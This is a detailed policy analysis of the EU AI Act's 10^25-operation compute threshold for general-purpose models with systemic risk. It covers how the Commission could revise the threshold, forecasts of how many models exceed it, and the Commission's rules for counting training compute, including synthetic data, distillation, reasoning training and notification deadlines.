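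Article 52 lets the developer contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of the model's specific characteristics. A company might show that it used its compute inefficiently and produced a model no better than much smaller ones. If the Commission isn't convinced, the duties apply. The argument has to concern the particular model, so a general complaint that 10^25 is out of date would probably fail.

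The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, test results, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The criteria also include the model's reach, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

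Under Annex XIII, the Commission can still apply the rules to an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But while developers must notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission has to find a model below it and justify a decision about it. As small models become more capable, the Commission will have to do more of the work.

### A power with no review date

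Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The word "shall" suggests an obligation, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary, and the article sets no date for considering one. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change, but not whether the threshold should go up or down.

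A delegated act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by three months. If the Commission adopted an act in January 2027, the new threshold would normally apply from April, or from July with an extension. The extended period of six months is about as long as the 180-day wait that the US Congress imposed in 1997 on changes to the supercomputer notice level, and later cut to 60 days.

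The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can also revoke it at any time. So far neither has had a reason to, because the Commission has not changed the threshold.

Governments began asking for a change before the duties applied. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI risk, supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital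 law.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended dozens of provisions of the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 51 and Annex XIII unchanged. It restated the article on delegated powers to add some new ones, but kept the original dates for the power over the threshold. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, while those for general-purpose models went ahead as planned.

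As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In late November, the consolidated text on the *Article 51* page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website still gave the threshold as 10^25. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists seven milestones, and none is a change to the threshold.

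### Up to 10^27 or down to 10^23

The threshold dates from 2023, when negotiators agreed on the Act. The largest training runs have grown since then, and developers have learned to do more with each operation. A regulator who wanted to adjust the threshold for both changes would have to decide what it should track.

One possibility is to keep it at the same distance from the largest runs. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, put the growth in training compute for notable models at four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Four outside experts wrote this study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service. They include Heim, the co-author of the earlier paper with Koessler. At fivefold growth, the threshold would have to rise over three years to:

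10^25 × 5^3 = 1.25 × 10^27

At fourfold annual growth, the threshold would reach 6.4 × 10^26 after three years. Even that may be too high for the coming years, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Developers can make their largest runs grow faster than that for a while by training for longer or putting a bigger share of their chips into one run, but not indefinitely. If the largest runs also grew 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would reach about 1.6 × 10^26 after three years.

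The leading companies may well outpace the chip market. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. That spending also pays for serving customers, so it doesn't directly measure how fast training runs grow.

The other possibility is to keep the threshold at the same level of capability. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer needs a third as much compute each year to produce an equally capable model, and the threshold has to fall:

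10^25 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23

After only three years, the two answers differ by a factor of about 3,400.

Researchers disagree about how fast efficiency improves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Other estimates are around sixfold, and the highest range from 16-fold to 60-fold. The next table repeats the calculation for each estimate. The costs assume 40% utilisation and Heim and Koessler's rental price of $1.80 per H100 hour.

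| Efficiency gain per year | Threshold after three years (FLOP) | Cost of a run at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^23 | $470,000 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 | $59,000 |
| 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^21 | $3,100 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 | $59 |

In the last row, about 33 hours of training on a single H100 could produce a model that matches one trained with 10^25 operations three years earlier, which is hard to believe. The highest estimates, if they are right at all, probably describe how quickly developers catch up with a recent leading model. They should not be extended over several years and down to a single chip.

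Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Researchers can measure the compute a model needs to predict a fixed text with a given accuracy, or to reach a given score on a set of difficult tests. Their answer also depends on whether they count gains from better training data and from training small models on the answers of larger ones. All of these gains matter to a regulator who cares about what a model can do.

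Better evidence would be expensive. Researchers measure how much an improvement contributes by training a model with and without it, and few can afford to do this even once at the scale of the largest models. Erben and colleagues suggest that the authorities could pay for some of these experiments. They also warn that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly, so even a good estimate of the past rate of improvement might not help much in setting the next threshold.

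If the threshold can't be corrected even in a direction everyone agrees on, it matters which of the two aims the law supports. Article 51 seems to fit the first better, because it relies on "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines by comparison with the most advanced models, and those models change every few months. On a literal reading, a model that led the field in 2023 and is now far behind no longer meets the definition, although its capabilities are the same.

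### How many models are above the line

At the end of 2023, when negotiators had just settled on 10^25, four models in Epoch AI's database were above it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many there would be by the end of 2028. They worked from the total amount of compute available, in four steps:

1. They assumed that the compute used for all AI work would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold growth and the 6.3-fold growth in their historical data, with three times as much weight on the forecast.
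2. They assigned 40% of this compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the next two years. The rest goes to inference, experiments and other uses.
3. They assumed that the largest model of each year would take between about 5% and 50% of the training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used 90% of it.

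Kumar and Manning ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median for each year, followed in brackets by the range that contained 90% of the results. The counts for the two fixed thresholds are running totals, while the last column counts only the models released that year.

| Year | Total above 10^25 | Total above 10^26 | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
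|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The frontier-relative threshold looks much more stable, but comparing 15 with 165 exaggerates the difference, because 15 is a yearly figure and 165 is a total. The medians imply about 22 new models above 10^25 operations in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The yearly workload would therefore roughly double in three years under the fixed threshold, but hardly change under the relative one.

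Some of that stability comes from the method. Kumar and Manning assume that developers will keep dividing compute among large and small models in the same proportions, measured from the largest model, so the number of models close to the largest can't change much. The historical record gives some independent support. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest varied a lot but had no clear trend. It was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

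Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which all fell within their 90% ranges. This test is weaker than it seems, because they had used data from the same years to set up the model.

The forecast is probably low for most purposes. The database includes only notable models, meaning those that are widely used or cited, expensive, historically important or the best at something. The forecast also leaves out versions that other companies modify, though some of those companies could have duties of their own. But it includes models that developers release only in China or elsewhere outside the EU, and image and video generators that may not qualify as general-purpose models.

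Epoch AI counted about 24 models above the threshold at the end of 2024 and about 30 in April 2025, including two above 10^26. At that pace, the count would have reached around 42 by the end of 2025, close to the median forecast of 45. According to Bertuzzi, observers in April 2026 expected tens more models to pass the threshold within months, which also fits the forecast reasonably well.

Counts of training compute are partly guesswork, because developers often don't publish them. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 3.4 × 10^25 operations to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26. It based this on the company's remark that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4, which it labels speculative, is 1.5 × 10^26, and it thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. If that estimate is even roughly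 right, Opus 4 is above the EU threshold, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it is above 10^26.

Erben and colleagues also forecast the number of models above 10^25 operations, for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Their estimates across those dates ranged from 25 to 2,007. The low end was below the 30 or so that Epoch AI had already counted in April 2025. The Commission can't use a range that wide to decide how many people to hire. Kumar and Manning's narrower ranges are more useful, though they depend on trends from only seven years of data.

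The higher threshold has the same problem over a longer period. Epoch AI projects that the number of models above 10^26 operations will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which it says could make the threshold difficult to use after a few years.

### The advice to go to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. But they also write that 10^25 "may be reasonable depending on regulatory goals". Their study doesn't represent the Commission's position.

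They argue that a serious evaluation of a model takes time and specialists, so a regulator that has to examine a hundred models will examine most of them badly. They also argue that a given capability can become less dangerous as society adapts to it, for example because defenders use AI models too. This is possible, but it depends on defenders actually doing so, and compute figures don't show whether they do.

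If efficiency gains let smaller developers build models with dangerous capabilities, Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, after trying other legal tools. A lower threshold would also cover many old models. The Commission could avoid this by covering only models developed after a certain date, but the rule would then have two conditions, and they think it could still miss the leading models.

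About 23 models were above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 24 will be above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. By this rough estimate, the Commission would have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years, or about 3.2-fold a year, to keep the number of models above it near 25.

On that forecast, 10^26 was the right threshold for roughly the end of 2026. A delegated act adopted early in 2027 would take effect between spring and summer, and by the end of that year the median total of models above 10^26 would be 47. The number of new models may be a better guide to the workload, because old models don't all need fresh evaluations. There would be about 23 new models in 2027 and 34 in 2028, which is also more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues have in mind. One increase would therefore help for a year or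 so before the threshold had to be reconsidered.

### Three ways to keep the number current

Erben and colleagues consider three ways of updating the threshold, each with drawbacks.

The first is a threshold set relative to the frontier, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues object that developers would find it harder to plan, that the leading companies could influence the threshold through what they disclose, and that it would not account for efficiency gains.

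The planning problem seems smaller than they suggest. The largest known run can only get larger, so the threshold can only rise, except when someone corrects an estimate. A developer that plans to stay below it won't find itself above it halfway through training. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator fixes the threshold at the start of each quarter, which would remove most of the remaining uncertainty.

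Disclosure is a more serious weakness. A tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is 4.6 × 10^25 operations. A threshold at that level would have removed Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, from the rules seven months after its release because of another company's model, although Llama was no less capable than before. The threshold would also have rested on an outsider's estimate. If the true figure for Grok-3 were half as large, Llama would have stayed in. A company could also exempt its own medium-sized models by announcing a very large training run.

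Erben and colleagues suggest the option of basing the threshold on the overall trend in large training runs instead of the single largest one. This would make the threshold harder to manipulate, but it wouldn't account for efficiency gains. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year while efficiency triples, the capability a model can have without passing a relative threshold rises each year by the equivalent of a 15-fold increase in compute, compared with threefold under a fixed threshold.

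The second way is to review the threshold at set times, with advice from industry and technical experts. The study's summary recommends two reviews a year. Reviewers would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency. Because the compute used in the largest training runs roughly doubles every six months, each new threshold would need enough room for another doubling. Training runs usually take two to six months, so Erben and colleagues also want regulators to publish the range they expect for future thresholds so that companies can plan.

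They see two drawbacks. Companies could time their training or disclosures to suit the reviews, and six months or a year may be too long to wait after a breakthrough. The Act also allows twice-yearly reviews in the EU, but changing the threshold that often would be difficult because the period for objections can last six months. If the Commission decided on a change in January, the new number might first apply in July, when the next review was due.

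The third way is to have a permanent expert body watch the technology and propose a change whenever it sees a need. Erben and colleagues lean toward this in the body of the study. Permanent staff would build up knowledge that a committee meeting twice a year wouldn't have, and could react faster. But such a body is expensive, needs rules to keep it open and accountable, and could give developers little notice of new duties. Companies could still try to influence it by choosing what to reveal and when.

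Permanent staff and regular reviews work well together because the staff could prepare the reviews and call an extra one in an emergency. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is the obvious place for these staff, but it would need more people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. The July amendments gave the office exclusive responsibility for many AI systems built on models from the same company. They also require that the office get "adequate resources", but leave the amount to the normal budget process.

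### The case for leaving 10^25 alone

The best reason not to raise the threshold is that a training run of 10^25 operations now produces a much better model than it did in 2023. If efficiency has tripled each year, such a run at the end of 2026 matches one of about 2.7 × 10^26 operations using the methods of three years earlier. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data, took about 5 × 10^25 operations. A model that only just passes the threshold today would have been the most capable in the world when negotiators chose the number. If the negotiators were right to want such models tested, the case for testing them is just as strong now that several companies can build them.

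Supporters of a higher threshold can argue that the models of 2023 turned out to be manageable, so the current one was too cautious from the start. They may be right, and Erben and colleagues suggest raising the threshold if evaluations keep finding little risk. But the Commission has only been able to enforce the rules since August 2026, so it has had little time to collect such results. It needs to learn about the models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations before it decides to exempt them, and a higher threshold would end their developers' duty to report on them.

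The number of models also overstates the burden on companies. Most large models come from a few developers, and a company that has set up secure storage, a testing team and a procedure for reporting incidents can use them again for its next model. The burden is greater for a smaller European company with a single model just above the threshold, the case France and Germany seem to have had in mind. Such a company would gain more from lighter duties than from a higher threshold that its next model would soon pass.

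Kumar and Manning mention that, instead of removing models from the rules, governments could make the duties for less risky models more proportionate and hire more people to enforce them. For example, every developer of a model above 10^25 operations might have to submit a notice and a standard set of test results, while officials themselves evaluated only the 10 or 20 models that most needed it. The Commission can already choose which models to examine first, but it can't waive the duties that the Act places on every provider of a model with systemic risk. A formal two-level system would therefore probably need an amendment.

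A stable threshold is useful because companies decide on the size of a training run months ahead, and because lawyers, investors and foreign governments can all refer to the same figure. If the threshold misclassifies a single model, a provider can contest the presumption for a model above it, and the Commission can designate a model below it. These procedures work for a few unusual cases, but if most models above 10^25 operations turned out to be harmless, the Commission would be deciding on exceptions dozens of times a year, and it would be simpler to change the number.

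A threshold set too high is also harder to correct than one set too low. If the Commission keeps 10^25 for another year, some companies will do paperwork and testing that they might have avoided. If it moves to 10^26 and a model at 5 × 10^25 turns out to be dangerous, officials may learn of the model only after its release, and would then have to designate it under Annex XIII. Lowering the threshold again would take another delegated act and another three to six months, and companies that had just been freed from the duties would probably oppose it.

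## What the EU counts as training compute, and when developers must report it

The Commission has left the threshold at 10^25 operations, but whether a model passes it also depends on which operations the developer counts. Article 51 of the AI Act refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training". Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles, extends this to whatever a developer does before deployment to make the model more capable, and gives pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as examples. According to Epoch AI, pre-training took 90 to 99% of training compute while lawmakers were drafting the Act, so how developers counted the rest made little difference.

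The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) appeared two weeks before the obligations began and set out what developers should count as training compute. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with final authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It promised to revise them when technology or experience requires it, but set no date. As of spring 2026, the Commission's web page introducing them, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, mentioned no new edition.

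### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. An annex gives examples of what to include and exclude, and the Commission warns that the exclusions may change.

| Activity | Counts toward 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other step that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
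| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns | No |
| Training reward models, which score another model's answers | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
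| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

The European Commission considers that a model begins with its large pre-training run, and that everything the same developer does to it afterwards, even after release, is part of the same model. Pre-training and later reinforcement learning therefore count towards a single compute total in the EU, whereas a developer could have argued under the 2024 US proposal that they were separate runs. However, Recital 111 mentions only what happens before deployment, so a court may have to decide whether training after release counts.

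The definition of training compute can change a combined model's total by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer builds one large model from ten existing ones, each trained with 10^25 operations, which then work as its specialist sections. The Commission would add up the training of all ten and get 10^26. Erben and colleagues, whose study fed into the guidelines, would count only the largest and get 10^25, because combining models mostly pools abilities they already have.

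The Commission counts every operation equally, however many bits its numbers have. This works well for the common formats. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained on 32-bit numbers is only marginally better than one trained on 16-bit numbers with the same number of operations. Networks that store each parameter in a single bit are a harder case, since they replace multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the usual factor of six operations per parameter and token might fall to 0.16 for such networks. But they derive this figure from energy savings, and the Commission's rule counts operations regardless of how much energy they use.

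### The figures of 10^23 and one third

The Commission also used compute to answer two questions that the Act had left without a number.

One question was which models count as general-purpose, since even the lighter duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, apply only to those models. Recital 98 suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. The Commission turned this into an indicative figure of 10^23 operations for models that can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. For this purpose, developers count only the compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, so the same model can have two different official totals.

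The 10^23 threshold only roughly identifies general-purpose models. Of the eight small models the Commission used to justify it, one with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it, while one with 600 million exceeds it because its developer trained it on about eleven times as much text. The Commission treats the result as a starting point, so a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, and a model below the threshold can be if it is exceptionally versatile.

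The Commission raised the figure before it applied, from 10^22 in the spring draft to 10^23 in the July text, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. In a footnote, the Commission explains that the draft had relied partly on research models from universities and non-profit groups, which it no longer considered representative. The figure isn't in the Act, so the Commission could raise it by publishing a different document.

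Under the Commission's indicative criterion, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, that is about 1.3 × 10^25, which alone would exceed the threshold for the largest models. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24, so a company that modifies the model can come under the rules sooner when the original developer keeps its compute secret.

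The Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more compute. It accepts that few modifications reach a third today and says the rule is mainly for the future. Orrick notes that under the draft, a developer's own modifications could also create a new model, but the final version applies the one-third rule only to modifications by other companies.

### Synthetic data

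Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written. This can take compute to train the model that writes the text, to run it, and to train the new model on the result. The Commission counts the compute used to train the new model, and also the compute used to generate the text if the data isn't public.

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. A model needs about two operations per parameter to generate a token and about six to train on one. If a developer generates ten samples for each one it keeps, and the generating model is the same size as the model being trained, generation takes 20 operations per parameter for every six spent on training. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and uses ten, and the compute for all 100 counts as training compute.

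Generating synthetic data can take a sizeable amount of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, a small model known for its heavy use of synthetic data, Epoch AI estimates that it took the equivalent of about 25% of the pre-training compute, and calls this a relatively extreme case. Developers now also use models to filter data, rewrite it and build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. The general rule probably covers much of this work, but the annex gives little guidance on which parts to count.

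The exception for public data exists because nobody can reliably tell published synthetic text from other text on the internet. It weakens the proxy, because two models that learned the same things from the same generated text can have different totals depending on whether the text was public. Erben and colleagues would have left out all reusable synthetic data for consistency, but they acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation as something to count.

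### Distillation

In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student usually trains on the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. Developers do this because small models are cheaper and faster to run. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta distilled its small and medium Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth.

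When a student model is distilled from a larger teacher model, the Commission counts the compute used to train the student but not the teacher. The general rule presumably also covers the compute used to run the teacher to produce material for the student, which Erben and colleagues would count. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, takes the broader view that a distilled version still counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model did. The Commission's broad idea of a model's lifecycle gives this view some support when the same company makes both models, but the annex is clearer and explicitly excludes the teacher's training from the cumulative total.

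Distillation probably weakens compute as a proxy for capability more than any other practice that affects the total, because much of the student's ability comes from operations counted in another model's total. Counting all of the teacher's training would create the opposite problem, since a teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would put every one of its students above the threshold, even one small enough to run on a phone. Counting a share of the teacher's training would be fairer, but no one knows how to calculate that share. Erben and colleagues consider it exceptionally difficult to work out how much an auxiliary model's training improves the data it produces. Excluding the teacher's training is therefore a reasonable accounting rule, but it relies on the Commission to use its power to designate capable distilled models individually.

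### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Developers teach a model to reason by giving it problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming and having it attempt each one many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely.

The EU counts the compute used to change a model's parameters, and its general rule appears to cover the compute used to generate the attempts the model learns from as well. Leaving out the attempts could make the total meaningless. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and only 10^11 to learn from it, so counting only the learning would have captured less than 0.2% of the compute. The Commission excludes the training of reward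 models. However, Epoch AI points out that developers may generate millions of answers to build one, and that OpenAI researchers credited such a model with part of their success at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Reasoning training first became important with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared o1, in its high setting, with GPT-4o, the model they believe it was built on. o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, it scored 95%, compared with 50%. They estimate that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and think that using the same amount for more pre-training would hardly have changed the scores.

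OpenAI has not confirmed the link between the two models or the amount of compute, so the 10% is a guess. The comparison also overstates the effect of training, because part of the gain comes from inference, when o1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The evidence from DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from about 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used roughly a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

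These results also cast doubt on the one-third rule. If another company had turned GPT-4o into o1, it would have greatly changed the model's abilities while using far less than a third of the original compute. The rule would not have identified that company as a provider, though the Commission could still have treated it as one, because its actual test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk.

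The share of compute that goes to post-training has risen quickly. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took only about 1% of the pre-training compute for Llama 3.1 405B. They put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, and say they probably would not have expected this a year earlier. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months in 2025, far faster than pre-training compute. At that rate, reasoning training that used 10% as much compute as pre-training would match it within five months. After that, it could grow only as fast as the company's total supply of chips. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had run the reinforcement learning for Grok 4 at the scale of pre-training, but it did not publish an operation count.

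A larger share for reinforcement learning makes the compute total more informative in one respect, since a developer that doubles its compute through reinforcement learning also doubles its official figure. But the EU gives all operations the same weight, and an operation used for reasoning training may add much more capability than one used for pre-training. A weighted total would be more accurate in principle, but the right weights would depend on the quality of the base model and how much reasoning training it had already had, and they would change every few months.

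### Inference after release

A finished model can use extra compute to reason for longer or to produce many answers and pick the best. A company can also connect it to a web browser or programming environment. In Epoch AI's comparison, OpenAI's o3 did considerably better with tools than without them, although its training compute was the same.

The EU doesn't count inference compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the AI Act, the revoked US order and the planned British code of practice, and finds that none of them ties a duty to inference compute. Erben and colleagues think a threshold for developers should exclude it, because customers mostly decide how much is used.

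Adding inference to the total would create new problems. A developer can't know before training how many questions people will ask the model. The sum over all users would also mostly measure popularity, so a simple chatbot with 100 million users could rank above a powerful research model with a few hundred. Compute per task is more relevant to what a model can do, but it varies between tasks and a company can change it at any time. It would be more useful for setting the conditions of a test than for triggering legal obligations. The AI Act allows for this, since developers of the largest models must assess risks throughout a model's life, and the Commission advises those who contest their classification to describe the tools they expect the model to use.

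### A broad definition or a list of techniques

If the Commission had published a list of techniques that count in 2023, it would probably have named pre-training and fine-tuning but left out generating millions of attempts at mathematics problems, which became important a year later. A list would, however, have been easier for developers to use and left less room for dispute than the phrase "contributed to the model's capabilities".

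Erben and colleagues therefore recommend counting everything unless the regulator excludes it. In doubtful cases, they suggest counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They warn against excluding techniques because of their purpose, such as safety training, since these can also make a model more capable. They also worry that detailed rules could lead engineers to avoid a promising method because of how the law counts it.

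One of their proposals would have weakened the definition considerably. They wanted to reduce paperwork by letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the training compute, unless the authorities ask for it. The training that turned GPT-4o into o1 would have qualified as minor, by Epoch AI's estimate. The study acknowledges that techniques that use little compute can have large effects. The Commission didn't adopt the exemption.

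For a law that has to last, a broad definition with exclusions seems better than a list of techniques that count. A broad definition covers new techniques as soon as they appear. Its likely mistake is to include a model unnecessarily, and the developer can contest that classification. Under a list, a new technique would go uncounted until officials noticed it and revised the text. The exclusions can become outdated too, and reward models may be an early example.

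The Commission can also change who is covered by revising its guidelines on what counts as training compute. If it decided to count the training of teacher models, many small models would pass 10^25 FLOP without any change to the threshold. Parliament and the Council can block a delegated act that changes the threshold, but they cannot veto guidelines. This makes the definition easier to update than the threshold, and less predictable for developers.

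### Two weeks from knowing

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model passes the threshold or "it becomes known that it will". The Act's drafters assumed that companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two-week period starts. Otherwise, the developer must keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model.

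The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the developer calculated it. A developer that fails to notify can face a fine, and the Commission can classify the model without a notice.

Erben and colleagues list six points in a project at which a developer could know that it will pass the threshold.

| Point | Time relative to training | What the developer knows |
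|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before | Available chips, rough size of the model |
| Design of the model | 1–3 months before | Approximate parameters and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Design confirmed by small test runs |
| Commitment of resources | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and reserved chips |
| Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
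| End of training | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final total |

They recommend starting the two weeks when the developer commits resources, because it is then confident of the figure but hasn't yet spent most of the compute. Their study is inconsistent about when this happens. In the table, it is between a few days and two weeks before training. In the summary, they say developers are typically certain one to three weeks before training, but recommend a first notice when developers finalise the allocation of compute, "typically 3-4 weeks before training begins".

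A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold of 10^25 operations. If it knows four weeks before training starts, it must notify at least two weeks before the start, but if it knows only two days before, it can wait until the twelfth day of the run. A run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation reaches 10^25 operations in about three days, so in the second case the Commission could learn of the model about nine days after it passed the threshold.

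How early a developer knows that its model will reach the threshold also depends on how far above it the developer plans to go. Meta fixed its budget of 3.8 × 10^25 operations before it ran its scaling experiments. Even with half that compute, the model would have passed the AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so Meta would have known at the planning stage. A company that plans for 1.1 × 10^25 may not be sure until much later. The Commission's test is whether the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. For the largest models, this points to an earlier date than the one Erben and colleagues prefer.

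An early notice gives officials time to prepare but little information about risk, because there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest further notices when training ends and when the model is final. Early notice is also awkward for developers, who must submit any challenge to the classification with the notice and, before training, can support it only with forecasts of test results. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the challenge.

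### Models that keep training

The six points are based on a project with a beginning and an end. Some developers may update a model continuously, or do a lot of new post-training on an existing one. They can then skip the design stage and many of the test runs, which leaves less time between the decision and the result.

Suppose a company releases a model after 7.2 × 10^24 operations and spends another 5 × 10^23 each month on improving it. The total passes the 10^25 threshold in the sixth month. If the company approves a full year of training on the day of release, it knows then that it will pass the threshold, and has two weeks to notify. If it decides on the budget month by month, it knows only when it approves the sixth month. The notification deadlines are about five months apart, even though the model and the training are identical.

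Erben and colleagues propose starting the two-week notification window when a developer commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a defined period, but they don't suggest how long that period should be. Six months or a year would make the rule workable, though a company with short budget cycles would still notify later than one that plans further ahead. The Commission treats all later training as part of the same model, so it is clear which compute to count, even if the notification date remains uncertain.

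### Checking a declared figure

Developers may use any estimation method that stays within the Commission's 30% margin of error, but must document their assumptions. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report two estimates, one from the hardware and one from the model's parameters and training data. The regulator would compare the two and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product, to decide whether the model is above the threshold.

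In 23 cases where developers had published enough information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is more than the 30% the Commission allows. The geometric mean of two estimates that far apart is within about 18% of each. For Llama 3.1 405B, the mean is between 4.0 and 4.2 × 10^25, close to the 4.1 × 10^25 from NVIDIA's more detailed count.

A comparison like this would catch careless mistakes, such as a missing training stage, much better than fraud, because both figures come from the developer, who could adjust them to match. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat a gap as evidence of a violation only if it exceeded a factor of ten. For gaps between those sizes, officials would have to ask for the underlying data. They could also add a third estimate based on the energy used in training, which developers already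 have to document.

The Commission's exclusions make the hardware estimate harder to use, because chip records show how long the machines ran but not whether they were training the model, testing it or building a reward model. A developer would have to separate these activities before the two estimates could match. Erben and colleagues advised against excluding specific techniques partly for this reason.

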